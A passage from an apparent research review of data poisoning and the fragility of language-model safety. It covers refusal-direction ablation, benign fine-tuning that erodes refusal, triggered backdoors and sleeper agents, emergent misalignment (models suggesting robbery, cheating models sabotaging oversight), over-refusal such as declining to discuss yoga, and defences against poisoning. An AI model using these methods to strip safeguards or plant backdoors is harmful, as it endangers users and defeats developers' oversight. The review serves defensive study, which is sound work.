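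| Schwarzschild and colleagues, gradient matching | Misclassify one photograph | From scratch | 500 | 1% | 26% on average |
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | Misclassify one photograph | From scratch | About 640 | 0.05% | 80% of ten attempts |
| Carlini, CIFAR-10 count | Misclassify one photograph | Semi-supervised | 50 | 0.1% of unlabelled images | 67% across all datasets |
| Chen and colleagues | Misclassify one car from any angle | From scratch | 500 | 1% | 83% of new photographs |
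| Jagielski and colleagues | Cause errors throughout a group, using wrong labels | Whole network retrained | 126 | 0.5% | Error rate up 74 points in one group |
| Shan and colleagues | Change what a word produces | Further training of an image generator | About 200 | About 2% of the concept's clean data needed | More than 80% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Change a chemical concept, using false reasoning | Fine-tuning | 10 | 1% | Error in 43% of answers |
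| Souly and colleagues | Produce gibberish after a trigger | From scratch | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | More than 80% |
| Clarke and colleagues | Switch to German after a name | Fine-tuning | 5,000 | 4.8% | 72% |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Trigger an agent's hidden behaviour | From scratch, then later training | 50,000 | 0.01% | At most 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |

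## Are safety-relevant concepts easier to move?

Most of these counts come from ordinary subjects such as frogs, dogs and molecules, or from triggers. They don't show how many examples it takes to change the concepts that keep a language model safe. The number could be smaller, because models learn safe behavior late in training and from relatively little data.

The answer depends on which part of a model's safe behaviour an attacker wants to change: its recognition of harmful requests, its refusal to help with them, or its general character, which shows in its answers on any subject. In published experiments, training on a hundred harmless examples made models far less likely to refuse, while in similar experiments their recognition of harm hardly changed. The best-known changes of character took training on thousands of bad answers.

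### A direction for refusal

Developers train a language model on up to trillions of tokens of general text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests with a far smaller set of examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 256 safety examples reduced two open models' compliance with harmful requests from 6% to 7% to zero. If so few examples can strengthen a behaviour, a similar number might remove it.

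Refusal also has a simple form inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

*r* = *m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless).

They computed *r* at every layer and at several positions after the request, then kept the version that controlled refusal best. Removing the part of the activations along *r* largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding *r* made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

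Having a direction of its own doesn't make refusal more exposed than other concepts. One change to that single direction affects every refusal, but Arditi and colleagues also cite work that found directions for truth, humour, sentiment, language and topic.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that more than one direction controls refusal. They searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. (A cone here is the set of all sums of a few basic directions with non-negative weights.) They also found several refusal directions that are independent, meaning that intervening on one doesn't affect the others. Directions at right angles to each other aren't always independent in this sense, because later layers can mix them. Refusal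 should be harder to disable by accident in a model with several such mechanisms than in a model with only one, yet ordinary fine-tuning still weakens refusal in many models.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The averages that Arditi and colleagues compared differ in both harmfulness and refusal, because the models refused the harmful instructions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, which comes after standard markers that the chat format adds.

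At the end of the request, the model's representations of harmful requests that it answered were closer to those of other harmful requests. Just before the answer, they were closer to those of harmless requests that it also answered. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. The representation at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect what the request is about, and the one just before the answer seems to reflect what the model is about to do. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were roughly 84 degrees apart.

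Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning that it could and "No" meaning that it was harmless. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction appears to make the model produce words of refusal, regardless of what those words mean in context.

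### Harmless data that weakens refusal

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples with no harmful content, then gave it 520 harmful instructions. The model complied with none of them before fine-tuning and with 13% after training on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. When the researchers instead chose 100 examples likely to weaken safety, it complied with 71%, slightly more than after training on 100 openly harmful examples (66%). With another collection, Dolly, the figures were 8% for random examples and 53% for chosen ones.

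Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found a similar result in the same model. A judge rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The average score was 1.1 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and about 3.5 after training on 100 chosen ones.

These are not bridging examples in any obvious sense, since many of those He and colleagues selected were lists or mathematics questions, which don't lie between harmful and harmless requests. They affect refusal through the changes they make to the model's weights, much like the datasets with surprising side effects that Ye and colleagues generated.

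Guo and colleagues made newer models comply with far more harmful requests without selecting the training examples. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B went from complying with 6% of harmful requests to 75%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 7% to 64%. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as He and colleagues, so these settings can't explain why the random examples did so much more damage. But the models, test requests and scoring were different. He and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, whereas Guo and colleagues counted every answer classified as unsafe.

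The training also damaged the model's general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it was 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model's high compliance rate at that point is weak evidence of a change in refusal specifically.

The results with LoRA fine-tuning are better evidence. Llama complied with only 2% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 examples, but with 45% after training on 5,000, when its MMLU score was still 65%. A model can therefore lose much of its refusal behaviour while keeping most of its knowledge, but the number of examples needed depends heavily on the training method.

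The scarcity of safety data explains only part of why refusal is fragile. Guo and colleagues compared models given 256 extra safety examples with models given about 10,000, roughly forty times as many. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, harmful compliance in Llama was 86% with the smaller set and 60% with the larger. In Qwen it was 72% and 68%.

The kind of harmless data matters as well. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, using different random seeds, to produce 138 models. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. General instructions such as Alpaca usually had this effect, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually didn't. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, where the mathematics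 problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. In Llama 2, by contrast, He and colleagues had found random mathematics examples more damaging than random general instructions, so a dataset's effect on one model may not carry over to another.

### What the fine-tuned models still recognise

Cao and colleagues also tested whether their models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted linear probes to separate the two in each original model, then applied those probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation by d′, as Laubrock did for true and false statements. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained. For comparison, it includes a probe for whether a request was long or short, which is unrelated to safety.

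| What the probe detects | Where | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness | Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Request length | End of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Request length | Just before the answer | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of the original separation for harmfulness, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The shift was larger in models whose refusal had weakened more. The length probe also lost some separation just before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs that position in general, but the loss for harmfulness followed the loss of refusal much more closely.

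One of the requests asked for instructions on robbing a bank. Requests were scored just before the model's answer, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused the bank robbery request, which scored 1.02. After training on Alpaca, the model began to plan the robbery, and the request scored 0.52. After training on mathematics problems, the model still refused, and the request scored 1.01.

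The original model's scores poorly predicted which harmful requests would get through after fine-tuning, so these were not mainly borderline cases. If fine-tuning had only moved the boundary, the requests nearest to it would have crossed first. This looks more like a shift in representations than a shift in the boundary, and it happens at the point where the model is about to answer.

The evidence that recognition survives is a little weaker for unfamiliar requests. The harmful and harmless requests in the main test came from different datasets, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate to begin with. In models whose refusal had weakened, the median separation was 84% of the original at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Like other probes, these may detect information that the model doesn't use.

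Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stays largely unchanged even when a model is fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. This is a harder test than harmless fine-tuning, which gave the same result.

Guo and colleagues tried to show more directly that the change happens late in the network. They copied activations from a model that refused into its fine-tuned version and measured how much this raised the probability that the answer's first word would be a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations restored 97% of the lost preference for refusal. But a model computes its next word almost directly from those activations, so copying them would remove nearly any difference between two models, and the result doesn't show where in the network this difference began.

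The ease of recovery is stronger evidence that the model keeps what it needs to refuse. After training on 100 harmless examples had raised harmful compliance, ten safety examples brought it back to zero, and fifty were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. Even without further training, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama and from 60% to 2% in another.

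Quick recovery also supports the view that refusal is unusually easy to move, since it moves easily in both directions. Recovery helps in practice only if the developer notices the damage, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data has no obvious reason to test its refusals again.

### Stock refusals

Refusal might be fragile because of how models express it rather than because it concerns safety. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". Its answers to ordinary instructions were far more varied, and the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of them.

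They then trained models to respond to harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer written for each request. The models learned both fixed responses almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also gave them to harmful requests that were not in the training data, so learning a fixed refusal was much like learning any other fixed sentence.

The gradients showed a similar pattern. At the start of training, the last layer's gradient had a length of 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, but only 7.3 for the individual answers. The fixed responses produced larger gradients because they were unlike anything the model would normally write. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues argue that such responses are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they have little connection to the rest of the model's behavior.

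Three models trained on safe answers written for each request kept more of their safety through further fine-tuning. Afterwards, between 59% and 70% of their answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 75% to 87% for models trained on what the researchers label "hard" refusals. The models trained on request-specific answers still lost most of their safety, so stock phrases can explain only part of the problem.

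### A change of character

Some narrow datasets change a model's general character. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more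 misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which matters for poisoning because a reviewer is less likely to notice subtle errors.

The wearing off of a thin layer of safety training doesn't explain emergent misalignment, which also occurs in models that never had that training. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers in o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it, so safety training may offer some protection in that setting.

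To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. They picked out ten features, from 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

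The malicious character seems to come from the original training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning.

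Emergent misalignment is therefore a different process from moving a concept boundary. The model already has a representation of a villain, and the new data make it more likely to answer as one. These experiments give no evidence that it stops distinguishing good advice from bad.

The effect is also easy to reverse. After the insecure-code training, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely, and harmless data could reverse it even when unrelated to safety. The effect may also be less common in realistic data. When models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

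The drawback for an attacker is that the answers have to be wrong. Thousands of pieces of bad medical advice are not clean-label poisoning, even if each is hard to spot. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones, the misalignment also depended on the fraction that were wrong.

### Four goals in one experiment

The experiments described so far changed models after safety training. An attacker who poisons web text acts much earlier, and the poison has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared a safety-related attack goal with three others under these conditions.

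They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless, first on example answers and then on preferences between answers. They considered an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after all this training.

| Goal of the attack | Needs a trigger | Persisted |
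|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat private text from the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Prefer one product, or a false fact, to its alternative | No | Yes |

The safety goal was the only one that failed. If anything about safety made it especially easy to poison, one would expect the opposite. (The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, but the researchers didn't test the other goals at such low fractions.)

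One likely reason is that later training worked against the poisoning for the safety goal. The poisoned documents for that goal used harmful requests from a dataset called HH-RLHF, and the developer's safety training used safe answers from the same dataset, so it dealt directly with the kind of request the attacker had poisoned. The later training was much less likely to include examples that would correct a false belief about the size of Texas or a preference for one brand of printer.

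The attack may also have failed mainly because of the models' limitations. When the trigger was present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal or a useful harmful answer. The poison had changed how they responded to harmful requests, but not in a way that helped an attacker. A classifier that looks for harmful content would rate this gibberish as safe. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the full pattern, since they were trained on only about 5% of the data used in a full run.

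The result also conflicts with earlier research on "sleeper agents", in which safety training failed to remove a backdoor. The researchers had planted that backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data, which gave the attacker much more control.

Of the four goals, the preference for a product or a false fact is the most relevant to bridging examples, because it needs no trigger and so affects anyone who asks the question. It also survived, but the poisoned dialogues about facts were false, so even this attack doesn't show what correctly labelled text could do.

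### Refusing too much

A refusal boundary can also move the other way, so that a model declines harmless requests. This is called over-refusal, and it is most likely with requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

The number line from the first section shows how this can happen even when every label is correct. Suppose each request has a score for how alarming it sounds. Harmless training requests score up to 2, harmful ones start at 8, and the maximum-margin boundary is at 5. The model therefore refuses a harmless question that scores 6. If the developer adds that question to the training data with a helpful answer, the boundary moves to (6 + 8) / 2 = 7, and the model answers it. This is a bridging example used for a good purpose, but the model now also answers a mild-sounding harmful request that scores 6.8.

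Real models represent requests along more than one dimension, which gives developers a way around the trade-off. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, when a model refused a harmless request, its internal representation at the end of the request was still close to those of other harmless requests. The model had the information it needed to answer but refused anyway. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose using the harmfulness signal as a safeguard, and they found it particularly good at identifying over-refusals.

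Cao and colleagues' probes show the same difference in the original models. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, the probes flagged 47% to 83% of requests as harmful just before the answer, depending on the model, but only 1% to 6% at the end of the request. But at the end of the request, they also flagged only 27% to 51% of truly harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, compared with 97% to 99% just before the answer. Some of the difference therefore comes from a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

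Over-refusal also complicates the evidence on recovery. Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance back to zero with ten examples and checked that the model still did well on general knowledge and reading tests. Those tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, so a model that had started refusing every such question could still score well.

Many developers also screen requests with a separate classifier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can poison harm classifiers that developers keep retraining on fresh examples.

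### What a fair comparison would need

None of this shows that safety-relevant concepts are easier to move *because* they concern safety. Refusal also differs from a concept like "frog" in that the model learns it late, from few examples, and often as a stock phrase. To show that safety itself makes a difference, researchers would have to compare safety-relevant and ordinary concepts that are alike in these respects.

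Guo and colleagues come closest to testing whether safety-relevant concepts are easier to move. They gave models extra training on science questions (SciQ) or on knowledge of news articles (MUSE-News), then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples that had damaged refusal.

| Ability | Model | Original score | After extra training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Llama 3.1 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
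| Science questions | Qwen2.5 | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News knowledge | Llama 3.1 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News knowledge | Qwen2.5 | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

These losses are small next to the rise in harmful compliance, which went from zero to at least 60% in models with extra safety training. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning disrupts safety disproportionately. They also found that, in the last layer, the model's refusals became about 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights, compared with about 1.2 times for its science answers.

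But the comparison doesn't control for when the models learned each kind of ability. They already did well on the science questions before the extra training, so they had learned most of that knowledge earlier. The extra training raised scores in three cases, and in two of them the Alpaca examples then removed more than the whole gain. Llama's score on news knowledge, for example, rose 1.6 points and then fell 6.4. Abilities learned late in training may be fragile whether or not they concern safety.

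The margins may differ too. Suppose a model favors the right response by a margin of 1 on requests it should refuse and 4 on science questions, and fine-tuning reduces both margins by 2. The model then complies with every request it used to refuse, but none of its science answers change. So the percentage of changed answers doesn't show whether a concept moved further or started closer to the boundary.

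Alpaca also conflicts with refusal more directly than with science, because every example shows a model doing what the user asked. A fair test would need new data that bear equally on both concepts.

No published study appears to match safety-relevant and ordinary concepts for frequency, training stage and margin. Researchers could do this by training a base model to decline both harmful requests and requests about an ordinary subject, such as gardening, in the same round of training. They would use the same number of examples and the same variety of wording for each rule, and choose a subject about as common in the pretraining text as the harmful topics. They would adjust the training until the model preferred declining to answering by the same margin on both. They would then fine-tune it on harmless data from neither area and record how quickly each rule failed.

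A second version could add the same number of bridging examples near each boundary. In both versions, the researchers would have to measure recognition and refusal separately, since a model can lose one and keep the other.

The test would need many safety-relevant concepts and many ordinary ones. Ordinary concepts vary widely, as Rose and colleagues' two groups of clerical workers did, so a single safety-relevant concept could easily turn out more or less fragile than an ordinary one by chance. Safety relevance would also have to predict fragility after the researchers accounted for the concepts' other differences.

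## Can bridging examples be detected or neutralised?

Checking labels does little against bridging examples, because their labels are usually correct. A second team relabelling every image would call a crafted image of a frog a frog, just as the first team did. Defences therefore have to examine other properties, such as where an example lies in feature space or how much it changes the model.

### Filtering by neighbours

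In a feature collision, the crafted image looks like a frog but lies among aeroplanes in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this mismatch to detect it. Their filter finds each training example's *k* nearest neighbours in feature space and drops the example if its label isn't the most common one among them.

The filter works reliably if *k* is more than twice the number of crafted images, since otherwise these images could outvote the genuine ones around them. The developer doesn't know how many images were crafted but can choose a large *k*. Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to one to two times the number of examples in the largest class.

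In tests on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision images and all 510 Convex Polytope images. These sets of crafted images had all fooled an undefended model, but none of the attacks succeeded after filtering. The filter also removed 0.6% of the clean images in the feature-collision test and 4.3% in the Convex Polytope test, with hardly any effect on test accuracy. It became less reliable when the source class had less than about 70% as many examples as the other classes, because too few genuine neighbours remained to outvote the crafted images. Duplicating that class's images until the classes were equal in size solved the problem.

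Peri and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the filter, and they call for such attacks. An attacker who relied on collisions would need about *k*/2 crafted images, or 2,500 with the *k* of 5,000 used in the first test. It would be easier to switch to gradient matching, which doesn't need images close to the target item. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, report that the filter removed only 31 of 500 gradient-matching images, along with 464 clean ones. (Oddly, the attack then succeeded only 3% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 6 points. Removing about 1% of the training data shouldn't normally have either effect, so this result is hard to interpret.)

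Carlini's search for chains and LightShed's removal of Nightshade's alterations also depend on traces that particular attacks leave.

### What the filter does to honest examples

A filter that removes examples whose labels disagree with most of their nearest neighbours can miss a bridging example. Suppose destination-class examples lie on a number line at 0, −1, −2 and so on, source-class examples lie at 10, 11, 12 and so on, and the filter checks three neighbours. If the attacker adds an example at 4.5 labelled as the destination class, its nearest neighbours are at 0, −1 and 10. Two of the three share its label, so the filter keeps it, and the boundary midway between the classes' closest examples still moves from 5 to 7.25.

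Suppose instead that the true division lies at 8, and an honest contributor adds a correctly labelled destination-class example at 6. Its two nearest neighbours, at 10 and 11, are both in the source class, so the filter drops it. Yet this example would have moved the boundary to the true division, (6 + 10) / 2 = 8.

The filter enforces the boundary implied by the rest of the data. It catches collisions because they lie deep inside another class, but it can miss a bridging example in the gap between classes, and it can discard a genuine example that shows that this boundary is wrong. Peri and colleagues measured the filter's side effects by overall test accuracy, which would barely change if such genuine examples were lost. In one attack whose feature space they plotted, the filter removed every crafted image and two genuine ones, both outliers in their class.

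### Limiting the effect of each example during training

A developer can also keep every example and make training less sensitive to small alterations. The simplest way is augmentation, or training on randomly changed copies of each image. Mild forms flip or crop images, and stronger ones blend two images or paste part of one onto another. Augmentation is one of the few defences that researchers have tested against an attacker who knew about it. Flips and crops greatly weakened Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack, but the attack regained most of its success once the attacker applied similar changes while crafting the images.

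Differentially private training, which researchers developed to protect privacy, limits the effect of each example more directly. At each step, the developer shortens any example's gradient *g* that is longer than a limit *C*, replacing it with

*g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖),

and then adds random noise to the combined gradient. As Goldblum and colleagues explain, changing a few examples can then have only a limited effect on the model. The formal guarantee is weak, however. According to Hong and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 it holds only if the attacker alters a single training image.

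They compared this method with adversarial training, which teaches the network to classify altered images correctly, and with FrieNDs, which adds weak random noise and noise that the developer has chosen in advance to reduce accuracy only slightly. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. The developer started from a trained network in the Bullseye Polytope tests and trained one from scratch in the gradient matching tests.

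| Defence | Bullseye Polytope success | Accuracy | Gradient matching success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.5% | 65% | 92.3% |
| Differentially private training | 7% | 93.9% | 4% | 76.0% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 90.3% | 2% | 66.5% |
| FrieNDs | 10% | 90.2% | 8% | 87.6% |

Defending a network trained from scratch lowered its accuracy by 5 to 26 percentage points. Adversarial training did almost nothing against Bullseye Polytope, although Peri and colleagues had found that it stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks. Hong and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may add little to the crafted images because they are already hard to classify. They didn't adapt the attacks to any of these defences, and they name adaptive attacks on FrieNDs as future work.

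A developer can also filter out examples whose gradients have no close neighbours, because a crafted frog may need a gradient unlike those of ordinary frogs to push the model towards the attacker's goal. This filter has much the same weaknesses as Deep k-NN. An unusual but genuine frog can also have an isolated gradient, and an attacker who knows about the filter could try to craft many images with similar gradients so that none is isolated.

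### Guarantees from a vote

A certificate is a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the model's answer to a particular input, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer splits the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers by vote. A fixed rule based only on an example's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, assigns it to a part. Adding one example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

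Suppose 150 models vote "frog" and 90 vote "ship". The attacker does the most damage by making models switch from frog to ship, since each switch narrows the lead by two. After 29 switches, frog still leads by 121 to 119. After 30, the vote is tied at 120. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class that comes first in the list, so the answer is safe against 30 added examples if frog comes before ship, and against 29 if it comes after. In general, an answer with *n*₁ votes against a runner-up with *n*₂ is safe against

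⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *s*) / 2⌋

additions, where *s* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the altered image may go into a different part. The same vote is therefore safe against only 14 or 15 altered images.

No answer can be guaranteed against more than *k*/2 additions, so guarantees against many additions require many models. But with more models, each trains on less data, so the models are less accurate and disagree more often. The table shows the number of additions or removals for which correct answers are still guaranteed on at least half of the test images.

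| Dataset | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

On CIFAR-10, nine additions are 0.018% of the training set, and even this guarantee comes with accuracy more than 20 percentage points below an ordinary network's. The gradient matching attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 500 images. The proof doesn't cover attacks larger than nine additions, though the vote may still withstand them.

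Levine and Feizi's version that protects only against changed labels tolerated far more changes, 392 on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. It could do so because every model could learn from all the images without their labels. But that version assumes the images are trustworthy, and in a bridging attack they aren't.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, kept training fast by making each model narrower as the number of models grew. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, training 16 models took 2.9 hours, while a single large model took 5.3 hours. Classifying the 50,000 test images was slower, taking between 78 and 119 seconds instead of about 14. But even a unanimous vote of 16 models can guarantee protection against at most eight added images in a training set of nearly 1.3 million.

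Later methods improve the guarantee somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the models' training sets overlap in a planned way. But if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is right, voting is already close to the best possible defence when the models learn efficiently from few examples.

### Guarantees from denoising

Hong and colleagues limit the size of the alterations instead of the number of altered images. They add random noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The noise overwhelms the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model restores a plausible picture without them.

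For a certificate, the developer repeats the whole process many times, trains a model on each cleaned copy of the data, and takes a vote. If a share *p* of the models is almost certain to agree on an answer, no alteration smaller than

σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can change it, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small CIFAR-10 models this way, at 15 seconds each. Accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with the most.

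These certificates also cover only small changes. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 99%, the limit is about 0.58 for all the alterations in the dataset combined. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in one CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 produces a distance of about 3.5.

In practice, the method works far better than the proof suggests, even when the developer cleans the data and trains just once. With σ = 0.1, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. Gradient matching's success rate fell from 65% to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 92.3% to 86.5%. When the attacker was limited in the total change to each image instead of the change to each pixel, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time at that noise level. Stronger noise reduced this to 10% but lowered accuracy to 72.3%.

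Hong and colleagues conclude that either current attacks are weaker than they could be or the certificate is too pessimistic. They didn't test images crafted to survive the denoising. Their method also doesn't protect against bridging examples that need no alteration, such as an ordinary photograph of an ambiguous object. A vote among separately trained models covers that case, because its guarantee depends only on the number of added examples.

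### Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data

A developer who notices a change in a language model can look for the training examples that caused it. Attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour, often by comparing gradients, as influence functions do. These methods work well when the harmful examples are openly harmful. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones and found the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision.

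Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether removing the most influential examples prevents emergent misalignment. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then retrained the model without a fifth of the data. Removing random examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential ones lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55%.

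The influence scores were therefore informative, but filtering by them did little to solve the problem. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced at least as much misalignment as training on the full dataset, so a filter would have to find nearly all of it. A classifier of harmful text separated bad advice from good in a mixed dataset almost perfectly, and better than the scores did, but it was no better than the scores at choosing which examples to remove. The scores also worked best on the model that had produced them.

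A more basic limit of attribution as a defence against bridging examples is that the developer has to notice the behaviour before tracing it, and an attack on one item may leave everything else unchanged. Different attribution methods also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type may give an incomplete view. Paulo and colleagues studied advice that was plainly wrong, and no attacker was trying to hide it from the method.

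### Predicting a shift before training

Persona vectors let a developer check data before training on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector *v* as the difference between a model's average activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that don't. The refusal direction is also a difference between two averages.

To score a training example with question *x* and answer *y*, the developer also has the original model write its own answer *y*′, and computes

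*v* · (*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)),

where *a* stands for the activations. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would, so training on it should push the model in that direction.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared this projection score with influence functions on four datasets, each half ordinary and half flawed. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how "evil" its answers were. The projection score was about eight times as fast as influence functions and did better on bad medical advice and extreme opinions, which resembled the test questions. It was much less reliable on mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like an evil answer but can still affect a model's character.

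An even simpler score, *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*), worked well on conversations written by people. Training on all of them raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8, with no loss in its ability to follow instructions. The lower evil score may be partly due to training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

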